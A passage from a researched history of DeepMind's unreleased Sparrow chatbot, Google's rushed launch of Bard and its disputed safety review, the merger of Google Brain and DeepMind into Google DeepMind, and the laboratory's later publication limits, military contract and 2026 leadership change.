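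Walker (2023) published a second English version, *Interview with Demis Hassabis, CEO and Co-Founder of DeepMind*, that October in Ubiquity, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Walker left out most of Fulterer's comments and the details of her questions, which are the passages that most clearly tie the product to Google.

Hassabis was more likely describing a Google chatbot that DeepMind would contribute to than Sparrow under its own name. Given the timing, he may have meant Bard, although he spoke as if the requirements were still undecided less than three weeks before Google announced it. The interview is only weak evidence that DeepMind still planned a Sparrow beta.

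### Axios: a release "this year"

The firmest statement in the three interviews comes from the Axios reporter, who wrote that Hassabis "first told Time magazine" that Sparrow would be released "more widely" that year. Time had reported only that DeepMind was considering a release. "More widely" is also a little misleading, since the only outsiders known to have used Sparrow were paid participants in DeepMind's studies.

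Axios interviewed Hassabis itself but still credited the plan to Time. If he had confirmed it or given a date, the reporter would presumably have quoted him. The announcement of Bard had not ended talk of Sparrow, since nearly a month later Axios still listed Bard as Google's chatbot and Sparrow as DeepMind's.

Axios also raised the suspicion that Google had held back its chatbots for fear of undermining its search engine. Hassabis conceded that "of course, you have to respond to the current dynamics", but denied that fear was the reason, saying "it's about being responsible."

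The Decoder had made the case for that suspicion in January. Google makes a lot of money from every page of search results. A chatbot that answered the same questions would need another way to earn money, and if it earned less than search, Google's revenue would fall even if the chatbot succeeded. The Decoder found Google's official concerns about reliability and safety credible but thought this commercial problem might matter more. It suggested that DeepMind, Google's sister company, could launch a commercial chatbot so that Google would have an alternative ready if people began to abandon ordinary search.

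Hassabis's denial is at least consistent with what he said elsewhere. He told Fulterer that invented answers don't matter much in a chatbot meant to entertain, but matter a great deal when someone wants medical advice. He added that nobody can fully test a system that learns. Sparrow had both of these real problems. But Hassabis had an obvious interest in giving this answer. He also ran DeepMind, not Google's search business, so his account is better evidence of DeepMind's caution than of Google's motives.

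### How the press turned a possibility into a promise

Some outlets repeated the Time report accurately. The Independent wrote that Sparrow "could be released" as a private beta, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepMind's Sparrow vs OpenAI's ChatGPT* quoted the word "considering". Within a week, others made the plan sound definite. On 18 January, Tech Newsday's *Google linked DeepMind set to launch an AI to outclass ChatGPT* (2023) reported that DeepMind "has announced" that Sparrow would be available soon. A day later, Inquirer Technology's *Google AI Chatbot Will Soon Compete Against ChatGPT* (2023) said that DeepMind "will release" it. At Davos that same week, Hassabis told Fulterer that he could not give a date for Google's chatbot.

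Headlines tended to present a release as more certain than the articles did. gHacks ran the headline *Google's DeepMind announces upcoming launch of ChatGPT competitor*, but its article quoted Hassabis as saying only that Sparrow "could be released".

The clearest example is TechRadar's *Google's DeepMind says it'll launch a more grown-up ChatGPT rival soon* (2023), which describes the plan in several different ways. In the first sentence, TechRadar writes that DeepMind "could" launch a rival, and in the next paragraph it correctly reports that DeepMind is "considering" a "private beta". Further down, it looks forward to "that public beta" later in the year, and then calls a public beta "imminent", changing both who could take part and how likely the release was. Even The Decoder, which began by writing that Sparrow "could launch into beta", ended with a beta "announced for 2023".

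None of these articles seems to use information from DeepMind beyond the Time profile and the 2022 publications. They are evidence of how much people wanted a Google answer to ChatGPT that January, but they give no reason to think the beta was more certain than "considering" implied.

### Whether DeepMind had postponed a release

On 17 January, EMARKETER's *Google's DeepMind might release ChatGPT competitor Sparrow this year* reported that DeepMind had "postponed Sparrow's release" in September 2022 over public safety concerns. If this were true, DeepMind would have had a launch planned two months before ChatGPT appeared, and Sparrow would have lost its lead.

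Statements from the time don't support this. DeepMind introduced Sparrow as a research model and never gave a release date that it could have postponed. In his interview with VentureBeat, Irving explained why DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow and described the work still to do, but he did not mention a planned launch. The trade press did not mention a postponement either. In October, Evans (2022) wrongly reported in *DeepMind Unveils New AI Chatbot* that DeepMind had already "launched" Sparrow.

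The error probably originated at EMARKETER. The January article links to an earlier EMARKETER article whose URL contains the word "withholds". That word was accurate, because DeepMind had built a chatbot and chosen not to let the public use it. The January article instead described the decision as a postponement, which implies an earlier plan to release the chatbot.

Time may have encouraged the same impression by referring to "the delay" without saying what Sparrow was late for. The gHacks writer took the phrase to mean that Sparrow was coming later than ChatGPT, which is the most sensible interpretation because no earlier date for Sparrow is known.

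### Citing sources as the reason for the delay

Time attributed the delay to DeepMind's work on "reinforcement learning-based features that ChatGPT lacks", such as citing sources. This is puzzling because Sparrow could already cite sources in September 2022. TechRadar repeated Time's explanation and, two paragraphs later, gave DeepMind's 78% figure for answers supported by evidence, without mentioning the apparent conflict.

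Perrigo may have merged the point that Sparrow had features ChatGPT lacked with the point that DeepMind was being careful about releasing Sparrow. The Independent's version, in which Sparrow "reportedly has" such features, would fit this explanation. So would Hassabis's remark about being "cautious on that front", which makes more sense as a comment on releasing chatbots than on adding citations to them.

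Another explanation is that DeepMind wanted to improve Sparrow's existing citations. Some of them were irrelevant, and an error rate that is acceptable in a research paper could be embarrassing in a product.

DeepMind could also have been building a new Sparrow on a different language model, in which case it might have had to add citations again. Axios' statement that DeepMind was developing Sparrow "to be able to cite its references" is consistent with this, but the reporter may not have known that the 2022 version already could. DeepMind is not known to have mentioned a second version.

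Finally, the stated reason could have been an excuse to hide commercial worries or uncertainty about which Alphabet chatbot to release first. The interviews neither support this nor rule it out. It would have been a rather poor excuse, because anyone could see citations on the first pages of the Sparrow paper.

Time's wording best fits the explanation that DeepMind was improving a feature Sparrow already had. A company can "work on" an existing feature, and "like" suggests that citing sources was only one example. "Reinforcement learning-based" is still loose, since the prompted model could cite sources before any reinforcement learning, but this reading doesn't require a serious mistake by Time. The explanation that Time merged separate statements is almost as plausible. Either way, the link between citations and the delay comes from Perrigo's paraphrase. In the words Time quoted, Hassabis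 gave only caution as a reason.

### No date and no cancellation

Hassabis, DeepMind and Google seem to have made no further dated statement about the beta after the Axios article of 2 March 2023. No start date, invitation to testers or cancellation has come to light. A company can run a private test without telling anyone, so this silence is weaker evidence against a beta than it would be against a public launch. But no tester seems to have described one in the years since, which would be surprising if a chatbot that had attracted so much press attention had gone out to invited users.

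The press did not follow up on the story much either. When Google announced Bard, TechRadar added a note about it to the top of its Sparrow article but still described the public beta as "imminent" below.

By the summer, Hassabis was talking about Sparrow as finished work. In an interview for The Verge's podcast Decoder, published on 10 July as *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (Patel, 2023), he called it "our old" DeepMind language model and "an experiment" in factual accuracy and following rules. He said DeepMind had published it "a couple of years ago", although the paper was less than ten months old. Patel did not ask what had happened to the beta, and Hassabis did not mention it.

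## How Google answered ChatGPT with Bard

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, 111 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and less than three weeks after Axios wrote that Sparrow would come out that year. Google had kept Meena and LaMDA from general use for years, but its leaders began to accept more risk within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

### The "code red"

In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red", and Pichai upended the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Grant and Metz of the New York Times reported that Google had reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to AI products until its conference in May. The Advanced Technology Review Council, the panel of executives that was to oversee DeepMind's work, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, according to a later Times report that Deccan Herald reprinted. Pichai also called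 in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019. By January the company planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. (In December 2025 the roles were reversed, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over Google's Gemini, as Goldman (2025) reported.)

Google was worried about the threat to search, a business worth $149 billion. Its employees had been sending memos for years about adding chat to search, according to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. They also understood that the company hesitated because chat could reduce advertising revenue and because Google might be liable if a chatbot's single answer was harmful or plagiarised.

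Timnit Gebru, the ethics researcher who had left Google in a dispute two years earlier, told the Post that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. ChatGPT's apparent threat to the core business gave it that reason. Gebru is not a neutral observer, but her explanation fits the timing. Google's competitive position had clearly worsened that December, while LaMDA is not known to have become much more reliable.

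Google's executives told different audiences different things about how fast the company was moving. At an all-staff meeting, Jeff Dean said that Google was moving more conservatively than a small startup because wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for it, according to CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors*. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the review council that Pichai was pushing hard for a release and that AI projects should go on a fast track. That account comes from a recording of Jen Gennai, who attended the council meeting and ran the Responsible Innovation group, which checks products against Google's AI principles. The Times obtained the recording for an April 2023 report, which is available as Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

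### A hundred days to build a competitor

Google assigned Sissie Hsiao, a vice president, to build a competitor. She and more than 50 current and former employees later described the work to WIRED, which published its investigation in March 2025. Google gave the team 100 days, according to Quartz's summary of the investigation, and Hsiao recalled the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast". Google met the deadline if the 100 days started on or after 11 December 2022. WIRED reported that the team had about 100 people and that Google moved computing power to the project.

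Hsiao's team built on work already under way. According to an internal memo seen by CNBC, the LaMDA team was to put a response to ChatGPT ahead of its other projects, and some people would stop attending unrelated meetings. By late January employees were testing Apprentice Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA and could discuss recent events, which ChatGPT could not yet do.

Google was also comparing LaMDA with ChatGPT. In one riddle, three women are in a room, two of them have just given birth, and the babies' fathers then come in. LaMDA correctly counted seven people, while ChatGPT counted five. The same documents also include an amazed note that ChatGPT would pass Google's interview for a junior coding job, but the note doesn't mention whether LaMDA would. A handful of prompts can't settle which model was better, but they suggest that Google had reason to think LaMDA could compete.

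Apprentice Bard's answers could also be misleading. Soon after Google laid off 12,000 people, a tester asked whether more cuts were coming. The chatbot replied that, according to its "data base access", another round in 2023 was unlikely, and cited figures on revenue and the share price. A worried employee could have mistaken this answer for inside knowledge.

LaMDA was the convenient choice because Google owned it, had a team working on it and had already let some of the public try it in AI Test Kitchen. Bard used a smaller, "lightweight" version whose size Google did not give. The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, according to *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the paper that describes its training. A smaller model costs less to run for each user, so Google could serve more people and collect more feedback. It was probably also lower in quality, since Thoppilan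 and colleagues had found that larger versions did better on quality and, to a lesser extent, on safety and support from sources.

### What the deadline did to review

In December Gennai told her group of safety reviewers that it might have to compromise to release products faster, according to *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal. Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. Child safety still required a score of 100%, but for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested 80% or 85% might be enough for a launch. Google had also proposed a "green lane", a shorter process for assessing and reducing potential harms.

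The Times described a slide presentation that set different standards for different products. In search with a chatbot, Google would prioritize getting facts right and keeping out misinformation. In other products, it would try to curb problems such as misinformation and hate rather than prevent them. It is not clear which standard applied to Bard, which answered factual questions but which Google presented as separate from search. *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reported that in early March Bard's product lead was assuring employees that it was "not search". Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment".

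Google tested Bard on a large scale. In mid-February Pichai asked every employee to spend two to four hours on it, according to Business Insider, and about 80,000 people, roughly two-fifths of the workforce, had tried it by the launch, according to Fortune (2023). If each spent two hours, the total was 160,000 hours, far more than DeepMind's paid participants can have spent trying to break Sparrow's rules. But DeepMind published how often those attempts succeeded, while Google doesn't seem to have released a comparable figure for Bard, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the testing improved it.

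One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message and many agreed, according to Bloomberg. Others at Google thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

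The most serious dispute is over the formal review in March. People who spoke to the Times said that two members of Gennai's group assessed Bard's risks and recommended blocking the launch, and that Gennai then removed the recommendation and made the risks sound less severe. Bloomberg's sources said that she overruled the evaluation. Former employees told WIRED that the review was shortened and warnings were overruled.

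Gennai disputes much of this. She told the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks to the document, and that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with more training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google later told WIRED that no team with a say in the launch had recommended against it.

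These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Google's statement covers only teams with a say in the launch, and by Gennai's account the reviewers had none, so they could have recommended against it without making the statement false. It is harder to judge whether she played down the risks, because neither version of the document is public. The Times and Bloomberg both relied largely on unnamed people, possibly the same ones, but Gennai's own replies confirm that she changed the evaluation and that more senior people made the decision.

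Even before ChatGPT, Google's ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside its cloud business and a few sensitive areas such as biometrics, two employees told Bloomberg. Google had still held back Meena on safety grounds, but similar objections did not stop it from launching Bard in March 2023. After the launch, managers spoke of working at "Bard speed", and a legal review of a new feature could start and finish in a day, according to The Information.

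### The announcement and the telescope

Pichai announced Bard on 6 February in Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*. "Trusted testers" would get it first, and the wider public would get it in the coming weeks. He wrote that Bard drew on information from the web to give "fresh, high-quality responses". It could, for example, help explain discoveries from NASA's James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old, he suggested.

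Google used the same example in a short promotional video on Twitter. In one of the answers on screen, Bard suggested that Webb had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. But the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004, 17 years before Webb's launch. Reuters was the first to point out the error, on 8 February, shortly before Google held an event about AI in search.

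Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day and the company lost $100 billion in market value, according to Coulter and Bensinger's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. The Reuters reporters blamed both Bard's wrong answer and the event, which failed to impress investors and gave no details of when or how Bard would become part of search. Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's functions the day before. The error probably did so much damage because it seemed to confirm an existing fear that Google was falling behind.

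A Google spokesperson said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we're kicking off this week" with the trusted testers. So Google had published the advertisement before outside testing properly began. Hsiao later called the error "an innocent mistake".

### How a checked answer can be wrong

NASA's own announcement makes the mistake easier to understand. In September 2022, NASA published a post headed "NASA's Webb Takes Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World" and opened it by saying that, for the first time, astronomers had used Webb to photograph a planet outside our solar system (NASA, 2022). Both statements are correct because they refer to Webb's first such picture, but a hasty reader could take them to mean the first by any telescope.

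A search can make this misreading look like confirmation.

1. The chatbot writes that Webb took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system.
2. The software, or a person checking the answer, searches for Webb together with the first picture of such a planet.
3. The search finds NASA's post, which contains all the right words.
4. The claim appears to have the support of the best possible source.

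A checker could have caught the error by searching for which telescope took the first picture, without mentioning Webb. Reading further in the same post would also have helped, because it mentions that the Hubble telescope had already photographed planets of this kind. There is no public evidence that Bard or Google's staff relied on this page, so the example shows only how the mistake could have survived a check.

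LaMDA's design left room for such mistakes because it drafted a reply before looking for outside information to support or improve it, so a search could start from a false claim. Sparrow searched first and then used the passage it found to write its answer. Thoppilan and colleagues measured LaMDA's "groundedness", the share of replies making claims about the world that authoritative sources can support, but warned that groundedness does not guarantee accuracy. Google has not said how closely Bard followed the procedure in the paper.

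Sparrow's order of work did not guarantee a correct answer either, as its misreading of a swimming table showed, but it had the advantage of showing users the passage it had relied on. If NASA's headline had appeared next to Bard's answer, a careful reader might well have noticed the word "its".

### The launch in March

Bard's public version gave users less help with checking answers. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), the launch announcement of 21 March, described Bard as a "direct interface" to a language model and a complement to search. A "Google it" button suggested searches and opened the results in a new tab, but the announcement did not mention any evidence displayed beside each answer. Users had to decide that an answer needed checking and then find a source themselves.

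Google was at least open about the risk. The announcement included a list of houseplants in which Bard had got a scientific name wrong. Users had to sign up for access, a notice told them that Bard would not always be right, and Google limited the length of conversations to keep them on topic. Bard often offered several drafts of an answer to choose from. On the same day Pichai warned employees that "things will go wrong". (By May 2026 Bard's successor, the Gemini app, had 900 million regular users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).)

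### DeepMind's part in Bard

No public source shows that DeepMind helped build Bard before the merger, or that Bard used Sparrow's model, rules or training data. In his announcement, Pichai mentions DeepMind once, in a general sentence about progress in AI, and credits LaMDA for Bard. Hsiao and Collins do not mention DeepMind. The memo that CNBC saw assigned the work to Google's LaMDA team.

Another Google text is more informative because it includes acknowledgments. James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, traces Bard back to Google's research on conversation in 2015, the Transformer in 2017 and a chatbot in 2020 in *멈추지 않는 바드의 발전* (Manyika, 2023), part of the Korean version of Google's overview of Bard. He ends by thanking the Bard team, Google Research and colleagues working on responsible AI, but doesn't name DeepMind or Sparrow. He says Google's employees deliberately tried to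 make Bard fail, much as DeepMind's participants had done with Sparrow. But Anthropic and others were using similar tests by then, so this doesn't show that Google took the idea from DeepMind.

Some weak evidence suggests that DeepMind did contribute to Bard. In January, Hassabis spoke to the Neue Zürcher Zeitung as if Google and DeepMind would release a chatbot together. According to Analytics India Magazine, Alphabet said it moved DeepMind out of "Other Bets" because of closer collaboration with the rest of the group. Neither statement mentions work on Bard, and both could equally refer to Gemini, a separate project that Google Brain and DeepMind were reportedly working on together by late March, as Neowin noted.

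The people, model and research that Google credited for Bard all came from its own side of Alphabet. DeepMind's researchers may still have given advice that nobody recorded publicly, which would not be unusual between two laboratories with the same owner.

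## How Google Brain and DeepMind were merged

Google Brain and DeepMind began building Gemini together in early 2023, while Google was preparing Bard for public release. They were separate laboratories until Google merged them in April. Hassabis later told the newsletter Big Technology that Google merged them partly because projects such as Gemini need so many people and so much computing power.

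### Two laboratories competing for the same chips

Before ChatGPT was released, James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, had argued for combining the two laboratories' work because they were splitting scarce computing power. Google's AI leaders then took a joint plan to the board.

Jeff Dean made the same complaint in a short memo, which he described in a February 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*. Google Brain had people working on large language models, while other groups in Brain and Google Research worked on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. DeepMind had its own projects. Dean's examples included Flamingo and Chinchilla, the model on which DeepMind had built Sparrow. He wrote that "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources" and proposed a single effort to train one model that would be multimodal from the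 start.

One of the interviewers put a related criticism to Dean, that OpenAI had been willing to bet everything on one project while Google Brain gave everyone a quota of computing power. Dean said he would "somewhat agree".

Pooling the chips would bring only a modest gain. The Chinchilla study recommended increasing a model's size and its training text in equal proportion as computing power grows, and the computing power needed for training depends roughly on the two multiplied together. Two equal laboratories that combined their chips could therefore train a model about 1.4 times as large on about 1.4 times as much text, since 1.4 × 1.4 is about 2. That is hardly enough to justify a reorganisation. Dean's other complaint, that Google was dividing its best people and ideas, probably mattered at least as much.

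Dean chose the name Gemini, Latin for "twins", because two organisations were coming together. He also liked the reference to NASA's Gemini programme, which prepared the way for Apollo. He called the memo the origin of the project, but his account rests on memory. He described the memo as one page long in February 2026 and as half a page that May in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a conversation among four of Gemini's leaders. In the May conversation, he also suggested that Google should release the memo. He didn't date it in either interview, so it could be from before or after ChatGPT.

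The Information published a less flattering account in late March 2023, which The Decoder summarised in *Gemini*. Brain and DeepMind had each wanted to build a rival to GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month. Each model would have needed enormous computing power, so the two labs had "little choice but to work together", according to a person familiar with the situation. They reportedly planned a model with a trillion parameters, about 14 times as many as Chinchilla, and were training it on tens of thousands of Google's own AI chips. Dean was writing some of the code.

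The joint work had started only "in recent weeks, after Google stumbled with Bard", according to a passage quoted in DNA India's *Google denies it used OpenAI's ChatGPT to train its own Bard chatbot*. The Information also described "years of intense rivalry" between the labs, which Dean left out of his account.

In both accounts, computing power was short. They differ mainly on how willing the laboratories were to merge. The timing suggests that the laboratories needed a push. Manyika's argument had not led to a merger before ChatGPT's release, but Google merged them less than five months after it. Hassabis described those months as "wartime" and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked their tanks on the lawn", according to AI Book Review's review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*.

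Another review of the book, The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, says Pichai forced the change by demanding that DeepMind turn to building a large language model of its own. DeepMind had already built two language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, though Pichai may well have demanded a change of priorities.

### The announcement of 20 April 2023

Pichai and Hassabis each wrote a note to employees, and the company published both the same day. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis said the purpose was to build "more capable systems more safely and responsibly". In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) wrote that the new unit needed greater speed and simpler decisions. He added that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months", which fits the earlier reports of a joint plan.

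| Person | Role in the new structure |
|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind, in charge of developing its most capable general AI systems |
| Jeff Dean | Google's chief scientist, serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research and reporting to Pichai |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Head of Google DeepMind's research leadership and of a new scientific board |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Member of the research leadership team, reporting to Kavukcuoglu |
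| Eli Collins | Vice president of product, on Hassabis's leadership team |
| James Manyika | Head of what remained of Google Research, including work on algorithms, privacy, quantum computing and health |

Collins had co-written Google's announcement of Bard's launch a month earlier. His appointment gave the laboratory a senior product executive from the part of Google that had released a chatbot.

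The scientific board, with members from across the merged groups, was to oversee the progress and direction of research. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg were to choose its members with Dean and Ghahramani from Google's side. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned DeepMind's internal review committee or the ethics board that Google had promised when it bought the company.

Pichai called Dean's new position an "elevated role", but two people familiar with the reorganisation told Bloomberg that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Both descriptions can be true, because Dean received a grander title and reported directly to Pichai, but the people he had managed now worked under Hassabis.

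The merger changed Brain's culture as well as its boss. Dean had run Brain rather like a university, with researchers' interests shaping its work, whereas DeepMind had a "singular, top-down focus", according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post report from May 2023. The merged laboratory was to be more like DeepMind in this respect.

Pichai described Dean's first project as "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models". This was Gemini, although neither he nor Hassabis used the name. Hassabis did not mention Sparrow or any other chatbot. Pichai listed the two laboratories' achievements, from AlphaGo and AlphaFold to the Transformer, but left out Sparrow and LaMDA. These omissions don't show much, because neither man mentioned Bard, which Google had opened to the public only a month before.

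### One model and many products

Combining the teams' work took longer than the formal reorganisation. In August 2023 The Information, as quoted in Slashdot's *How Google is Planning To Beat OpenAI*, described two teams "with distinct cultures and code" and hundreds of people hurrying to release Gemini that autumn. Many of them worked in London or California, and Dean later called the eight-hour time difference "never a recipe for easy collaboration".

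Hassabis organised the work around "strike teams", a method DeepMind had taken from video game development, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). He moved researchers onto shared code and gave them a defined goal. In the May 2026 conversation that The Transcript Desk transcribed, Kavukcuoglu said that how a laboratory organised its teams had mattered less ten years earlier, because research was mostly exploration. By the time of Gemini, each model was a major operation that needed many researchers working on the same problem.

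The plan was also to replace many models with one. Google already used machine learning throughout its products, usually with a different model for each job. Oriol Vinyals, who had led some of DeepMind's work on general models, said it was clear from the start that one strong model could outperform many of these specialized models, but less clear that anyone could build a whole product around it.

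Kavukcuoglu and Dean both said that products would in turn improve the model by showing where it failed. Dean compared this with Search, where Google had long studied users' behaviour to find weaknesses. Kavukcuoglu said "we had to have something out there that people were actually using". DeepMind never released Sparrow, which learned only from people the company paid to rate and attack it.

Google consolidated its AI model development further in April 2024, when Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that all the Google Research teams still building models would move to Google DeepMind. Product teams would have a single source for models. Google Research would continue to work on computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science.

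Google's Responsible AI researchers moved into Google DeepMind at the same time, to be closer to the teams building the models. This could help them catch problems early. It also put them under the leaders responsible for delivering the models, which is a reasonable concern after the dispute over Bard's safety review. Pichai had moved some other responsibility teams to Google's central Trust and Safety group, so Google DeepMind did not control all of the checking.

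### Tighter rules on publishing

Google began to restrict the publication of its research before the merger. In February 2023, Dean told the research division that it could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products, according to two people who described the meeting to the Post. His department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, and he said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. The obvious example was the Transformer, the Google design on which ChatGPT depends.

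Many employees at the meeting welcomed the rule. "OpenAI was beating us at our own game," one told the Post. Brian Kihoon Lee, a Brain researcher whom Google had laid off in January, explained in a blog post that in peacetime a company benefits when its papers help the whole field grow, but in wartime it also has to care how much its competitors gain. Other employees feared that rival researchers would publish their discoveries first, or that managers would use the rule to bury controversial work, such as the paper that led to Timnit Gebru's departure. Some researchers left because of the restrictions.

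DeepMind was also moving towards secrecy before the merger. Hassabis told Time in January 2023 that the company might publish less because of "freeloaders". So the merger can't have started the secrecy, although it put both groups under leaders who favoured it.

By 2025, Google DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers, seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals and had to wait six months to publish some papers, according to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

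A six-month delay is easy to defend when competitors copy ideas within weeks. But researchers also alleged that the laboratory had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. That would be harder to defend, because it would protect Google's reputation, or help it avoid a dispute, without protecting any invention.

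In the Sparrow paper, DeepMind's researchers reported where their training had failed or had made social bias worse. A company that screens papers for unflattering results might not publish such findings, and outsiders would then find it much harder to tell which of its earlier methods a later model used.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was "hard to imagine" Google DeepMind releasing another project like AlphaFold so readily. This was only a prediction. AlphaFold had little to do with the chatbot race, and Google had less reason to keep such work secret.

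### Gemini's recovery

The best evidence for the merger is Google's later Gemini 3 model. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that it outperformed all its rivals in late 2025 and led OpenAI to declare a "code red" of its own. Google had merged the two labs about two and a half years earlier to catch up with OpenAI. In February 2026, Hassabis dismissed the idea of Google as a sleeping giant, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*.

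Nobody can say how two separate laboratories would have done with the same time and money. Google also designs its own AI chips, and Brin had come out of retirement to work on its models. It could pay for all this from its existing business, while OpenAI was testing advertisements and projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). DeepMind had this financial advantage before the merger because Alphabet already owned it. The merger added agreement on a single project. Hassabis made a similar point in April 2026, crediting the faster pace to pooled computing power and to people "pushing in one direction", according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*.

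Combining the work into a single project also gave it a single set of priorities, which Google seems to have got wrong in 2025. An engineer at the laboratory told Nolan that it had been preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while competitors moved ahead on coding and on agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In May 2026, Google announced that it would release Gemini 3.5 Pro the following month, but it missed that date and another in July. By August, its strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

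Three engineers blamed the delays on the neglect of coding, and Google conceded that it needed to improve at coding. A second laboratory might have chosen different priorities, or it might have chosen the same ones and had only half the chips to work with.

### What DeepMind gave up

DeepMind's founders had wanted to leave Google. Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards an independent DeepMind, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, according to Mallaby's account in Axios. Those efforts failed, but DeepMind kept its own research programme and some distance from Google's products. It lost much of that distance in the merger, which gave Hassabis control of Brain's researchers.

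The drawback became clearest over military work. Hassabis had said in 2023 that he sold DeepMind to Google partly because Google would accept his "red lines". In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reported that more than 580 employees, including senior researchers at Google DeepMind, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in June over the contract, and a group of London staff began a campaign for union recognition.

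This is good evidence that the researchers who built Gemini had little say over who used it. It is weaker evidence against the merger itself, because Alphabet already had the final say in 2022, and OpenAI, which no larger company owned outright, signed a similar contract. Still, an independent DeepMind could at least have decided for itself whether to sign. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using its products.

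### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, a researcher who had been at DeepMind for 13 years, took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He is responsible for the Gemini models, frontier research, and the teams behind the developer tools and the Gemini app, which succeeded Bard.

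Dean left Google the same day to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another of its best-known engineers. According to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), Vinyals and Quoc Le joined them, and Alphabet is a founding investor. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

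Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture", and Pichai said they had long discussed such a role. The change in practice may have been smaller than the change in titles. Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day. Hassabis came close to confirming this in his note, saying that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while".

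The title itself may matter more, since Google DeepMind no longer has a chief executive and Kavukcuoglu works in California, at Google's headquarters. Three engineers told Nolan that power was shifting there from London and that the laboratory was losing some independence. Google denied this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the laboratory would keep its own leadership and "research autonomy". Neither side has offered much proof, but the engineers' view fits events since 2021, when Google turned down the founders' request for a separate legal structure.

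The change also completed a rapid turnover at the top of the Gemini project. In May, Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Vinyals and Noam Shazeer, who had returned to Google after founding Character Technologies, met to recall how the project began. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June, and by the end of 5 August only Kavukcuoglu of the four was staying.
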